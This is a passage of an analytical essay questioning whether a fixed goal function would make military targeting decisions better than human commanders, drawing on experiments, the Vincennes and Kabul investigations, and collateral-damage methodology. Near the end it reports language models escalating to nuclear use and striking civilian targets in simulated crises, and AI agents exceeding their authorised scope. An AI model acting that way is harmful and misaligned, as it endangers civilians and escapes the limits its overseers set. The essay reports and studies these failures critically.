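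The interviews also suggest that moral convictions can prompt people to act. RealClearHistory's *Inside How Soldiers Make Decisions in Combat* (2021), a notice of the later book *Conflict* by Shortland, Alison and Joseph Moran, summarises their view that soldiers use "sacred values" to choose among grim alternatives. A sacred value is one that a person refuses to trade for anything else, such as never leaving a comrade behind. In the book, Shortland identifies two clusters of values as especially important, one egocentric and one empathetic.

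The researchers sought out people who had faced terrible choices, so we cannot use these interviews to estimate how often officers freeze. The interviews also provide no independent standard for what each soldier should have done, so we cannot tell whether a man who remembers agonising over a shot and then not taking it was over-cautious or right.

### When a moral value makes a choice easier

Hanselmann and Tanner (2008), in *Taboos and conflicts in decision making*, tested the effect of sacred values directly, though with students at the University of Zurich rather than soldiers. In their first experiment, 84 students imagined themselves in several situations. In one, the head of a village council had to choose between flood protection and a facelift for the village square. Most people hold only flood protection sacred, if either. Another situation required a choice between two sacred values,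 safety at work and environmental protection. An ordinary choice between job offers served as a comparison.

The students rated the difficulty of each choice from 1 to 7. The average was 2.89 for the ordinary choice, 2.34 where one sacred value was involved, and 5.25 where two conflicted. The choice with one sacred value upset them slightly more than the ordinary one, even though they found it easier. In a second experiment with 130 students, the order of difficulty was the same, with averages of 3.77, 3.11 and 4.64, but the extra distress over a single sacred value was small enough to be due to chance.

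So a person can feel the moral weight of a decision and still make it easily. An officer who would never risk a child's life will find it easy to hold fire, at least until that means abandoning his own men. Another officer might put his men first and find it just as easy to shoot. We can't conclude from either case that moral pressure generally makes commanders more restrained. The finding fits one part of the TNO proposal fairly well, because a sacred value works in a person much as a "red line" does in a goal function. If two red lines conflicted, the machine's designers would face the kind of choice that the students found hardest.

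Another experiment came closer to war by using two dilemmas that Canadian peacekeepers had described, although its 63 volunteers came from around a New York campus and were not a military sample. In the first dilemma, a soldier guards a camp while refugees outside beg for shelter from shelling, and he has strict orders to keep them out so that his unit stays impartial. Of the volunteers, 31 let the refugees in and 32 turned them away. In the second dilemma, 37 chose the humanitarian option and 26 chose the military one.

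Afterwards, some volunteers said they had relied on concern for others, some on their role as soldiers, and many on both. Those who had considered reasons against their eventual choice found the decision harder and expected to worry about it more (correlations of 0.33 to 0.46 across the two dilemmas). Sweating, measured by electrodes on their fingers, provided weaker evidence. It correlated with difficulty and worry among those who admitted the refugees (0.55), but the results for the second dilemma were mixed.

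This is decent evidence that conflicting duties trouble people. It cannot show that they become over-cautious, because neither choice in the refugee dilemma is clearly the cautious one. Opening the gate protects the refugees and endangers the mission, and keeping it shut does the opposite.

### Soldiers, rank and the cautious option

*Avoidant authority* (2023) reports the most relevant experiment, in which 234 serving US Army soldiers, both officers and enlisted, worked through eight scenarios on a tablet. Just over 60 per cent of them had deployed to a war overseas. Five of the scenarios were military. Each scenario included two forced choices, so every soldier made 16 decisions. In each choice, one option made progress towards the goal and the other avoided any action that might harm people.

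Before each scenario, the researchers told the soldiers to imagine that they were either a company commander or a more senior battalion commander. If responsibility makes people cautious, the soldiers should have chosen the avoidant option more often in the battalion commander role, but any difference was no larger than chance could explain. They rated the decisions in that role as slightly harder, by 1.31 points on a measure that averaged about 16.

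The soldiers also rated how powerful they felt in each scenario, from 0 to 100. In the military scenarios, soldiers who felt more powerful than usual were more likely to choose the avoidant option, but the effect was small, with each extra point multiplying the odds by about 1.01. For a soldier equally likely to choose either option, feeling 20 points more powerful would raise the chance of the avoidant choice from 50 to about 53 per cent. The researchers conclude that power makes people more avoidant. This seems too strong, because they assigned the ranks at random but could not assign the feelings. Something in the scenario may have made a soldier feel both more powerful and more careful.

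They attribute the result to accountability, because people with power expect to answer for what goes wrong. That may be true, but they did not measure accountability, and they recommend that others do. They also did not score any choice as right or wrong, and in some scenarios the avoidant option may well have been the better one.

About 16 per cent of the variation in avoidant choices lay between scenarios, and almost none lay between soldiers. In this experiment, avoidance depended on the situation, and no soldiers were noticeably timid or bold throughout. If the same holds for commanders, it makes little sense to call them over-cautious in general, and a remedy would have to suit the particular situations in which they wrongly hold back.

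The study by May and colleagues might seem to offer better evidence of harmful hesitation. Its 119 participants were mostly young women, and only six had experience of emergency decisions. In a panoramic simulation of a terrorist attack, a bomber held four hostages and threatened to detonate his explosive vest if anyone tried to free them, while a badly injured woman lay nearby. Participants could save the woman, try to save the hostages, defer the decision, refuse to decide, or answer that they did not know.

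Before the simulation, some participants read a "grim" version of their instructions, which added that it is not always possible to save everyone. May and colleagues counted saving the injured woman as the optimal choice. In the group with ordinary instructions, 75 per cent chose something else, compared with 40 per cent in the grim group. May and colleagues therefore recommend grim storytelling as a cure for inertia.

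However, the researchers classed a rescue attempt as sub-optimal, along with deferring and refusing to decide, and participants chose it more often than either of those. It was the boldest and most dangerous option, since it might have killed all the hostages. Much of what the grim instructions prevented was therefore rashness rather than hesitation. The instructions also told participants that it was all right to save only a few "rather than risk everyone", which comes close to giving them the answer. The fear of blame and regret that participants reported afterwards did not correlate significantly with their choices. This does not support the first premise, though a simulation may be too safe to make anyone fear blame.

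None of these experiments measured over-caution in targeting. To measure it, researchers would have to show officers a series of targets with known chances of being hostile, agree in advance how bad each kind of mistake would be, and find the probability at which the officers start to shoot. They could then raise the moral stakes in one group and the threat of punishment in another, and see which changes that threshold. In an experiment with Australian cadets that did involve decisions to shoot, the cadets appear to have erred mostly by shooting unarmed figures. For now the first premise is a plausible guess, because there is fair evidence that people find hard moral choices difficult, but hardly any that such choices lead officers to spare targets they ought to attack.

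### Judgement after the event

Evidence for the effect of blame is somewhat better. *Avoidant authority* cites an earlier simulation of counter-terrorism policing, in which people who had to account for their decisions shifted from trying to save lives to protecting themselves and their careers, and a study in which police officers performed worse when they felt accountable. Police officers work under different rules from soldiers, but armies also have inquiries and promotion boards.

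The law requires those who judge an officer to disregard what came to light only afterwards, and how much he has to fear depends on whether they can. Broude and Levy (2019), in *Outcome Bias and Expertise in Investigations under International Humanitarian Law*, tested this by having participants read about hypothetical attacks, including one based on Kunduz. All participants received the same facts about what the commander had known, but some were told that civilians had died and others that none had.

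*How do you judge tough military decisions?* (Furze, 2019) draws on an interview with Levy to report results for four groups: Israeli students with combat experience, Israeli students without it, students in Melbourne, and Australian Defence Force officers. All four showed outcome bias, tending to call the attack unlawful if it had gone badly and lawful if it had gone well. The Israeli students with combat experience showed the least bias, and the Australian officers showed less than some other groups. Broude and Levy conclude that people with operational experience may be less prone to the bias than legal experts.

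This study was about judges, not commanders, but it suggests a possible source of the extra 10 in the threshold model. If investigators punish any officer whose target turns out to be a civilian, however good the officer's reasons, then every officer has a motive to demand more certainty than the law requires. Levy told Furze that, according to other research, people act more safely if they know that others will judge them in hindsight. She thought this might be a problem if it made commanders afraid to make riskier decisions.

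But the same bias protects a reckless officer who is lucky. If he bombs a crowd on poor evidence and everyone in it happens to be a fighter, his judges will probably approve, and other officers may follow his example. Outcome bias could therefore make an army too cautious in some respects and too careless in others. It is not obvious which effect is larger.

The German prosecutor's lenient treatment of Colonel K. hardly suggests that prosecutors are eager to convict. But courts were still dealing with the strike in 2016, seven years later, and an officer might reasonably fear such an ordeal even if he expected to win. Better investigators could reduce that fear. Levy suggests giving reviewers a sense of field conditions, possibly through virtual reality, and more exposure to decisions that turned out well and badly. This would address the fear of unfair blame while leaving the moral decision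 with the commander.

### Do strict rules tie soldiers' hands?

Many soldiers who complain about over-caution blame their orders rather than their consciences. In July 2009, two months before the Kunduz strike, General Stanley McChrystal, the American commander of ISAF, tightened the limits on air strikes against houses where civilians might be. Some troops and their supporters at home protested that he was tying their hands. US defence leaders revived the complaint in 2025 and repeated it in 2026. In September 2025, Pete Hegseth, the head of the US defence department, told an assembly of generals and admirals that he would do away with overbearing rules of engagement.

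The complaint has some merit. In the apartment building case that van Diggelen and colleagues describe, a rule against bombing would leave the soldiers to storm the building at greater risk to themselves or give it up. Fighters who know the rule can also deliberately shoot from houses. In the threshold model, a strict rule keeps the threshold high even when H is unusually large, for instance because soldiers are trapped and will die without air support. A commander who obeys such a rule may hold fire when law and ethics would favour an attack.

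Supporters of strict rules argue that soldiers in a firefight see only some of the consequences of their decisions. McChrystal reasoned that an army that kills villagers can lose the population's support even if it wins the fight. A dead farmer's relatives may join the insurgents or stop warning patrols about bombs in the road. A fighter who escapes today may offer a safer target tomorrow. If so, A is larger and H often smaller than they look to a frightened platoon, and a rule that raises the threshold corrects the platoon's judgement. It is harder to say how far this worked in Afghanistan, because we can't observe how the war would have gone under looser rules.

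At Kunduz, Colonel K. refused even the low pass that might have scattered the villagers, so the stricter rules did not make him too cautious. In Kabul in August 2021, an American drone crew watched a man's car for hours and then killed him and nine other civilians. Both disasters would probably have been less likely if someone had demanded more certainty.

However, these cases do not prove that recklessness is more common than over-caution. Journalists and prosecutors look into an air strike that kills children, but there may be no inquiry when an officer spares a fighter who plants a bomb a month later, and often nobody will connect the two events. Most known errors are therefore attacks that should not have happened, and over-cautious decisions could be common but leave little record.

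Strict rules may also affect some soldiers more than others. *Calibrating the moral compass*, a study of British infantry, found that inexperienced soldiers relied on rules when they had to decide whether to kill. Experienced soldiers used their own judgement and weighed short- and long-term risks to themselves, their comrades and local people, including people who might have been enemies. A strict rule could therefore help inexperienced soldiers but hamper experienced ones who would have judged better without it.

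If commanders hold back because of restrictive orders, the TNO proposal would change very little. A machine with those orders hard-coded as red lines would be barred from bombing the apartment building in the same circumstances as an obedient officer, whether or not the officer felt moral pressure.

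## Would a fixed objective remove errors of bias and haste?

The TNO researchers also hoped that a goal function would prevent plain mistakes. Their hope depends on the second premise, that haste and poor information cause commanders to make errors they would otherwise avoid, and on the fourth, that a machine would apply fixed criteria more reliably in the same conditions.

A decision to use force has roughly three steps. Someone establishes the facts, such as what kind of aircraft is approaching or who is sitting in a car, then weighs the values at stake given those facts, and finally acts on the result by giving an order or pressing the right buttons in the right sequence. A goal function fixes the values used in the second step, but it does not establish the facts. Whether it would reduce errors therefore depends on which step commanders get wrong, and official investigators have traced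 this closely in two American disasters.

### Seven minutes in the Persian Gulf

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air flight 655, an Airbus flying from Bandar Abbas in Iran to Dubai with about 290 people on board. The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) contains the findings of Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the inquiry, and his superiors' comments. The ship's combat system, Aegis, had recorded radar data and many of the buttons the crew pressed, so Fogarty could compare what the crew told the ship's commander, Captain Rogers, with what their instruments showed.

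Rogers had little attention to spare. The Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off. One of its guns had jammed, and the ship turned so sharply at 30 knots to keep the other pointed at the boats that books and loose equipment fell off desks in the combat information centre. Bandar Abbas served civilian and military aircraft, and Iran had recently moved F-14 fighters there. Intelligence reports had warned of an attack over the 4 July weekend. A year earlier, the Iraqi air force had mistakenly hit another American ship, the USS Stark.

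The first serious error was misidentifying the airliner. Aircraft carry transponders, which answer a radio query with a code, and the airliner gave the same ordinary code throughout its flight. A sailor aimed his query at the airliner on take-off, but left the query pointing at the airfield for almost 90 seconds while the airliner flew on. He received a military code, probably from another aircraft on the ground, and reported an F-14.

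The crew then got the airliner's altitude wrong. It climbed steadily from take-off until the missiles hit it at 13,500 feet. But in the last 20 to 30 seconds before Rogers decided to fire, a crew member reported over the ship's internal circuit that it was descending, and witnesses remembered him shouting towards the end. His own screen showed it climbing. The officer advising Rogers on air defence had the same figures but passed the report on without checking them. Rogers could not easily have noticed the mistake, because the large displays he was using did not show altitude.

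A psychiatrist and a physiologist from the Navy's Medical Corps examined the mismatch and suggested "scenario fulfillment" as the explanation, in which someone convinced of a story unconsciously distorts or rejects whatever does not fit it. After the F-14 report, the crew expected the aircraft to attack, which would mean descending. One supervisor remembered seeing an altitude of 7,800 feet. The airliner passed through that height as it fell, 33 seconds after the missiles hit it.

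This is good evidence for the second premise, though the medical team gave its opinion after the hearing had closed. Fogarty also thought that the crew member might have mixed up the figures for range and altitude. Not everyone made the mistake. One officer on the Vincennes told Rogers that the aircraft might be commercial. On the frigate USS Sides, which was not in the gun battle, an officer watched the aircraft pass 11,000 feet, judged it no threat to his ship and turned his attention elsewhere. But he reasoned partly from the F-14's poor ability to attack ships, so he may have misidentified the aircraft too.

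It is harder to fault how Rogers weighed the values. He had permission to fire when the aircraft came within 20 miles, but he waited because his crew had detected no radar signals from it. He turned the firing key when it was a little over ten miles away, less than four minutes after he first heard of a possible threat. If an F-14 had been diving at his ship, few people would accuse him of caring too little about civilians. The reviewing officers held that he had applied the rules of engagement correctly. They were judging a fellow American officer and put much of the blame on Iran, so a reader may discount their verdict on culpability. Their account of what went wrong is more credible because it contradicts the crew's testimony.

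The crew also made mistakes in the third step, though these did not change the outcome. For more than a minute, the officer who had to release the missiles could not complete the authorisation sequence on his console, which kept displaying a message to select a weapon.

### Would different weights have saved the airliner?

The threshold model from the discussion of over-caution can show how much the values mattered. Suppose that the aircraft is either a fighter about to attack or an airliner. Wrongly firing would kill the 290 people on the airliner, and wrongly holding fire would lead to the deaths of 40 of the ship's crew. If every life counts equally, firing minimises expected deaths when the probability of an attack is above 290/330, or about 0.88.

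The crew's reports might have made a reasonable officer 95 per cent sure of an attack, in which case he should fire. The ship's own data might have justified only 30 per cent. He should then hold fire by a wide margin, because firing has an expected cost of 203 deaths and holding fire has an expected cost of 12. (Apart from the 290, these figures are invented.)

To reverse the first result by changing the weights, a legislator would have had to count one passenger as more than 2.6 sailors. The ratio of 10 to 6 from the refugee example would raise the threshold only to about 0.92. A weight high enough to save the airliner would also make ships hold fire against real fighters when the ships' crews were 95 per cent sure of an attack. Correct information about the aircraft would have saved it at any of these weights.

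The American task force in the Gulf already had one criterion fixed in advance, a standing instruction to label every aircraft coming from Iran "unknown assumed enemy". General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, ordered a correction when he reviewed Fogarty's findings. The people who wrote the instruction had presumably had time to think and were not under fire from gunboats, but they still led crews to start from the wrong assumption. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought that even without the F-14 report the label would have obliged Rogers to treat the aircraft in much the same way.

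The experts who knew the case best disagreed about whether reading the ship's instruments perfectly would have been enough to prevent the attack. Fogarty thought that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied on the ship's data alone, and Crist thought the false report of a descent might have been pivotal. Crowe doubted this, since a climbing aircraft could still attack from 13,000 feet and Aegis was not designed to identify types of aircraft. If perfect reading would have been enough, a simpler change than a machine that read the data directly could have provided much of the benefit, such as Fogarty's suggestion to put altitude on the captain's large display.

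### Eight hours over Kabul

The crew of the Vincennes had minutes to decide, but on 29 August 2021 American forces watched a white Toyota Corolla in Kabul for about eight hours before they destroyed it, killing three men and seven children. General Kenneth McKenzie, then head of Central Command, described the day almost hour by hour in a press briefing, transcribed in US Central Command's *General Kenneth F. McKenzie Jr. Commander of U.S. Central Command and Pentagon* (2021).

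Three days earlier, attackers had killed 13 American service members and many Afghans at the city's airport, where the United States was evacuating people. In the 36 hours before the strike, commanders received more than 60 pieces of intelligence about further attacks, some of which conflicted. One recurring detail was that ISIS-K, the Afghan branch of Islamic State, would use a white Corolla. As many as six drones watched a compound that McKenzie's staff linked to the group.

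At 8.52 in the morning a white Corolla arrived there, and the men in it collected a bag. The car then drove to a building that housed an office of the aid organisation Nutrition and Education International. Men unloaded bags and jugs, and in the afternoon they loaded the car with items that analysts took for explosives. At 4.51 it backed into a compound about three kilometres from the airport, the closest it had come all day, and two minutes later the drone crew fired.

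Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, then reconstructed the events and interviewed 29 people under oath. The Department of the Air Force's one-page summary, *Investigation into 29 Aug CIVCAS in Afghanistan* (2021) ("CIVCAS" means civilian casualties), lists confirmation bias among the causes, along with execution errors and communication breakdowns. Confirmation bias is the tendency to notice and favour evidence for what one already believes. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, Said gave the example that the analysts had seen someone hand over a computer bag and knew that the airport attackers had also used one.

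A man carrying a bag could be an aid worker or a bomber, and a day of surveillance yields dozens of similarly ambiguous details. An analyst who already suspects the driver can read most of them as evidence against him, so more time may have strengthened the mistaken belief that he was a bomber. Even the blast seemed to confirm that belief, because the fireball was too large for one small missile. McKenzie later said that a propane tank had probably caused the fireball.

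This complicates the second premise. McKenzie spoke of "extreme time pressure" when he compared the strike with future operations, but in the same briefing he insisted that it was "not a rushed strike". Both statements may be true, since the crew watched for hours but had to decide quickly once the car was near the airport. But if the bias persisted through eight hours of watching, haste cannot have been its only source.

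The people who ordered the strike do not seem to have undervalued civilian lives. They waited until the car had stopped and set the missile to explode inside it to limit the harm. They believed the only other person nearby was a man they took for an accomplice. A goal function multiplies the weight of a civilian life by the forecast number of civilian deaths, so if the forecast is zero, the product is zero whatever the weight. A heavier weight could have made a machine require more certainty about the driver, but it could not have made the machine count children it had not detected.

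Kaufman and Liebermann report for CNN, in *Air Force review of Kabul strike that killed 10 civilians finds significant*, that the inquiry had found signs that children were at the site two minutes before launch. McKenzie said that a later review of the video had shown a few partly hidden figures moving in the compound. Software that flagged such figures at once might have saved the children. It would have supplied a fact at the first step, which a human commander could have used without any goal function.

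| Step | USS Vincennes, 1988 | Kabul, 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Establishing the facts | The crew took a climbing airliner for a descending F-14 | Analysts took a harmless driver for a bomber and missed the children |
| Weighing the values | Defensible if the aircraft had been attacking | Defensible if the car had held a bomb and no civilians had been near |
| Acting | The crew fumbled the launch sequence, but the missiles hit the aircraft they had fired at | The missile hit the intended car, though Said also found unspecified execution errors |

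The Kabul column warrants more caution because the full report is classified. JURIST's *New York Times releases redacted US military report on failed Afghanistan drone* (2023) describes 66 pages from a separate military inquiry, which the newspaper obtained through a lawsuit, but these also contain redactions. Just Security's *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike* calls Said's findings narrow. Said warned against drawing conclusions about other strikes from such an unusual one, but the article finds reasons in his own account to doubt the drone programme's basic methods. If that criticism is right, the fault at the first step went beyond one team's mistakes, and a machine trained on the same methods could repeat it.

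Specifying in advance how people must establish the facts might well have helped. Said recommended procedures against confirmation bias and a review of how crews check for civilians before a strike. A commander could, for instance, appoint someone to argue throughout the day that the driver is innocent, and hold fire until hearing that person's case. Such a rule still leaves the weighing of lives to the commander. It is a much smaller change than TNO proposed, and it deals more directly with what went wrong in Kabul.

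### Machines without fear

The strongest case for the fourth premise comes from Ronald Arkin, an American roboticist who designed an "ethical governor" to stop a robot from taking unlawful shots. *The Ethics of Acquiring Disruptive Technologies* (Pfaff, 2020) summarises his argument that machines often have greater situational awareness than soldiers and are not influenced by fear, anger, revenge, self-preservation or misplaced loyalty. Arkin therefore expects them to break the laws of war less often. He also thinks they could avoid scenario fulfilment, because a program has no desire for a particular account of events to be true.

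The Vincennes case supports him up to a point. The ship's main computer never linked the military code to the airliner, and its altitude figures were correct. A machine that used those figures would not have concluded that the airliner was descending. Rogers also fired partly out of self-preservation, because his ship's defences would become less effective once the aircraft was within ten miles. The captain of an uncrewed ship, safe ashore, could have let it come closer and learned more. In the threshold model, the harm from wrongly holding fire falls almost to zero if the ship has no crew, so the threshold for shooting rises towards 1.

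But this advantage comes from taking the crew off the ship, regardless of the values in its software. It also disappears when the machine is protecting other people. Rogers, for example, was responsible for a second ship, the USS Montgomery. The crew operating the drone over Kabul were in no personal danger from the car and made their mistake while trying to protect people at the airport.

A machine can also make something like the crew's error without feeling anything. Suppose it starts with a 10 per cent probability that an approaching aircraft is hostile, so the odds are 1 to 9. It sends four warnings and gets no reply. Its designers have estimated that an attacker is three times as likely as an airliner to ignore a warning. If the machine treats the four silences as independent, it multiplies the odds by 3 four times, which gives 81 to 9, or a 90 per cent probability. But the pilot may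 be busy with take-off and not listening to that channel. In that case the last three silences add no evidence to the first, so the machine should multiply the odds by 3 only once, which gives 3 to 9, or a 25 per cent probability.

These numbers are invented, but the problem is plausible. The Vincennes and the Sides sent repeated warnings, some of them on a military channel, and Fogarty thought the airliner's pilot was probably too busy to monitor the civilian emergency channel. A careful engineer could build a model that allows for the possibility that the pilot did not hear the warnings. An engineer who overlooked it would build a machine that became very confident for a bad reason and repeated the mistake every time, on every ship that carried it.

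Machines can also fail when they act. Pfaff mentions three remotely controlled armed robots that the US Army sent to Iraq in 2007. Soldiers reportedly never used them because their guns moved when they should not have. He accepts that machines may sometimes behave more ethically than people, but denies that this settles whether an operator has reason to trust one. Trustworthiness seems the right standard for the fourth premise. Freedom from fear removes one cause of error, but only tests in realistic conditions can show whether machines make fewer errors overall.

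### Measures that miss what people meant

Even with accurate facts, a machine maximises what its designers measured, which may differ from what they wanted. Pfaff describes a program that some American units in Iraq used to choose the safest routes for their convoys. The program rated roads using records of past attacks. One road had once been among the most dangerous in the area, so convoys had stopped using it. Because nobody had been attacked there recently, the program rated it as one of the safer routes and recommended it to a convoy. Insurgents attacked the convoy on that road and killed American soldiers.

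The soldiers clearly wanted to avoid being killed. The designers had used recorded attacks as a stand-in for danger, which works only while convoys keep using all the roads. It failed because people had sensibly heeded earlier warnings and stopped using some of them. Someone who knew the roads could have spotted the fault immediately, but more deliberation about values would not have revealed it.

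A goal function for the use of force would need many stand-ins of this kind, because no sensor measures civilian harm or military advantage directly. Suppose four civilians are in a courtyard, and a function adds 10 points of harm for each civilian a camera detects. The camera detects three of them by day and one after dark. The function gives a daytime strike 30 points of harm and a night-time strike 10, so the machine selects the night-time strike, even though either strike would kill the same four people.

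Designers could correct the count for the camera's detection rate. If the camera detects 75 per cent of people by day and 25 per cent at night, dividing the count by the detection rate gives four civilians in both cases. But the designers must know the rates, which will vary with trees, walls and weather. They must also notice that the function needs the correction, which is harder in a function with dozens of terms than in an example with four people. The TNO researchers fairly criticise military staffs for measuring effort when they should measure effects, but designers can make the same mistake in a goal function, on a larger scale.

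A staff officer with a spreadsheet of attacks might have made the same error and recommended the abandoned road. But he might also have remembered, or asked a driver, why there had been no attacks. The machine's designers can add such a check only for the mistakes they expect.

### Situations nobody foresaw

Pfaff imagines soldiers bursting into a room to look for an insurgent, and several children with knives running towards them. In a Sikh village, the soldiers might know that many Sikhs carry a ceremonial dagger and see from the way the children run that they are playing. Pfaff thinks that giving a robot this ability would be daunting and perhaps impossible. The robot would have to infer what the children intend, and work out which of the countless facts available to it are relevant.

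The second difficulty is a version of the frame problem. One new fact can change the meaning of many others, and a program that checked them all one by one would take too long. Pfaff's pessimism, expressed in 2020, now looks partly out of date, since current language models can readily explain what a ceremonial dagger is. But recognising the dagger through a shaky camera in a dark room, in the second before someone fires, is much harder than explaining it in text.

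Elands and colleagues (2023) would handle such gaps by returning control to the human operator as a fallback. But they would take the operator out of the loop only where keeping him there is unrealistic, so he may get control back in the very circumstances that led the designers to take it away.

When a machine stops and hands control to an operator, the harm depends on how much time remains. Rogers had about three minutes and forty seconds from the first mention of a threat to his decision, and he had been commanding the ship all morning. An operator who gets control with one minute left must first understand what the machine was doing and why it stopped. If that takes 45 seconds, he has 15 left to decide. The commander in the refugee scenario at least knew the situation before she lost her picture of it. The operator also gets none of the relief from moral pressure that the 2019 proposal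 was meant to provide.

Designers could reduce the problem by having the machine hold fire while it waits for a person. That is a sensible default when delay does little harm, as may have been the case at Kunduz, but it does not help against incoming drones, where holding fire can get people killed.

The handover rule also works only if the machine can detect that its model has failed. Any competent designer would plan for both an airliner and a fighter leaving a shared airfield. A machine that mistook one for the other would treat the case as familiar and would not trigger the handover. The same is true of a man loading a car in Kabul. The rule therefore covers situations that nobody foresaw but not confident mistakes about ordinary ones, and both disasters involved such mistakes. In cases like these, the handover matters less than checking beforehand that the system interprets its observations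 correctly, which Elands and colleagues also require of designers but admit can be challenging.

### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers have started to test whether current language models act calmly in simulated wars. The results are relevant to Arkin's hope, although nobody designed these models as weapons or gave them a legislator's goal function to follow.

In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of rival nuclear powers against each other in 21 games. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games, and no model chose to give way or withdraw. GPT-5.2 was fairly restrained in games without a time limit, but it escalated sharply as a deadline approached. A machine that presumably feels no panic can therefore still behave differently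 under time pressure, because it recalculates its potential losses as time runs out.

Toby Drinkall, in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), looked at the law of war more directly. He ran 90 crisis simulations with GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1 and recorded which targets they chose. All three attacked civilian objects, which breaches the principle of distinction, at rates between 16.7 and 66.7 per cent. Llama averaged 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation and Gemini 0.90. The models also accepted more civilian harm in later turns.

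Both studies are poor guides to how a real system would perform. The scenarios were either presented as games or easy to recognize as games, and companies have since released stronger models. Neither study had human players in the same games, so they cannot show that officers would have done better. But three models given the same scenarios differed almost fourfold in how often they struck civilian targets, so the choice of supplier matters a good deal, and a buyer cannot assume that a system will be restrained just because it is a machine.

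Incidents in 2026 and developers' own reports show that advanced AI agents sometimes exceed their authorised scope. For the TNO proposal, this is a separate concern from bias or haste. Even excellent criteria written by a legislator will be of little use if the system meant to apply them does not reliably stay within its limits.

### Ship-defence guns and other narrow systems

Such results do not count against every automated weapon. The Goalkeeper gun on Dutch warships does one job in a setting its designers know well, and it cannot switch to another method of doing that job. Engineers can test it against targets, count the failures and repeat the trial after each change.

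The fourth premise is most plausible here. Pfaff points out that when a missile is approaching fast, waiting for a human decision may be fatal. He would allow systems that leave no time for human intervention only where commanders can trust them to perform at least as well as soldiers, and a close-range gun may well meet that test. Few civilian objects fly at a warship at such speed, so the facts are comparatively easy to establish. There is also little to weigh, since shooting down a missile over open sea will seldom endanger a civilian.

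Aegis was a tested system too, and Fogarty found that it had functioned as designed. The airliner was shot down because people had to identify a radar track in crowded airspace, near an airport shared by civilian and military aircraft, and the system could not do that for them. A machine does best where identification is simple and few values conflict, but the TNO researchers wanted a goal function mainly for operations where identification is difficult and many values conflict.

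## Can the criteria be written down in advance?

The more values conflict in an operation, the harder it is to write a goal function for it. This is a problem for the third premise of the TNO argument, that the right people can set usable criteria beforehand. They can write the criteria as absolute prohibitions, numerical limits or weighted goals.

A hard case with invented figures helps to compare these forms. A senior enemy commander is staying in a house 20 metres from a small clinic with patients inside. A drone is watching the house, and its smallest missile can seriously injure people up to 25 metres away. No fighters are using the clinic, so nobody may attack it. The house is a lawful target, but the rules on precautions and proportionality still protect the patients.

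### Prohibitions

The ethical governor that Ronald Arkin designed for armed robots works mostly through prohibitions. It is a layer of software outside the part of the robot that plans attacks. It turns sensor data into evidence about the scene, then checks the planned shot against constraints that programmers took from the laws of war and the rules of engagement. The governor blocks any shot that would break a constraint. For example, a constraint might forbid any strike with a clinic inside the weapon's hazard radius.

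People can read such a constraint and predict what it will do. But the result is the same whether the man in the house is a junior fighter or is about to order a massacre, and even if the staff evacuated the clinic an hour ago. Programmers could add exceptions, but each one requires the sensors to establish another fact, such as whether anybody is left in the wards. If the clinic stood 30 metres away, the constraint would allow the missile even against the junior fighter.

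Brutzman, Blais and colleagues (2022) describe a more elaborate system in *Doctrine and Ethics Compliant Autonomy Using An Ontological Framework*, developed largely at the US Naval Postgraduate School for unmanned vessels. They write a mission as a flow chart that both people and software can read. Each box is a goal, such as searching an area. The vehicle leaves the box when it achieves the goal, fails for good, or detects that continuing would breach a constraint. An impending breach has its own exit because it often calls for a different next step from an ordinary failure. In the clinic case, that exit could lead to a box in which the drone keeps watching and requests instructions from a human commander.

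Before the mission, a program checks that no route through the chart breaches a constraint. The Naval Postgraduate School's *Ethical Control of Autonomous Systems* presents this as a way to give commanders confidence that unmanned systems will follow their orders and do nothing those orders forbid.

The check depends on two large assumptions, which Brutzman and colleagues acknowledge. The vehicle must be able to tell when a breach is imminent, and the mission plan must already have settled any conflict between ethical priorities. These are the difficult parts of the decision beside the clinic. The formal language also causes problems because it treats whatever the model leaves out as unknown rather than false. If a rule requires an approving officer for every strike and the plan names none, the software may infer that an unnamed officer exists instead of reporting the mistake. The researchers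 are working on a remedy.

Prohibitions still support part of the premise. People can write "ask before using lethal force" long before a mission, and the rule will probably still make sense during it. But a prohibition does not specify how to balance the patients' lives against the military gain.

### How American analysts estimate civilian casualties

Armed forces have tried to express part of that balance as a number. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015) sets out how American analysts were to predict civilian harm from a planned strike. An analyst first checks the target against a no-strike list, which includes medical facilities, schools and refugee camps, and then draws a hazard area around the target, whose radius depends on the weapon. If nothing civilian lies inside that area, the estimate is "low" and the analyst can stop.

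Otherwise he works through up to five levels of analysis. He looks for a weapon with a smaller radius, or a delayed fuse that makes the bomb explode underground or inside the target. If people nearby are still in danger at the fifth level, he estimates how many the strike will kill or injure.

To estimate casualties in a building, the analyst multiplies the floor area by the number of people that a reference table gives per 1,000 square feet, and then by a casualty factor of either 1 or 0.25. Suppose the clinic has 3,000 square feet, and the table gives eight people per 1,000 square feet by day and four at night. With a factor of 0.25, the estimate is 3 × 8 × 0.25 = 6 casualties by day and 3 × 4 × 0.25 = 3 at night.

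The Joint Chiefs of Staff warned against presenting such an estimate as a precise "casualty count". The estimate leaves out passers-by whom analysts cannot predict, weapons that malfunction, and secondary explosions. These omissions can matter more than what it includes. On 17 March 2017 American forces bombed two Islamic State snipers in a building in Mosul, and the bomb set off explosives that the group had planted there. Defense Daily, an American trade publication, reports that more than 100 civilians died. The officer who approved the strike did not know that civilians were inside, and the investigator found that the officer would have refused if he had known. A numerical limit would have helped only if someone had first found out about these people.

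### What the cut-off value did

The commander compared the estimate with the non-combatant casualty cut-off value, a number set in the rules for the operation. If the estimate was higher, the command had to refer the target to the Secretary of Defense or the President, unless the rules delegated the decision to someone else. With a cut-off of 5, the daytime strike beside the clinic would need higher approval, but the night-time strike would not.

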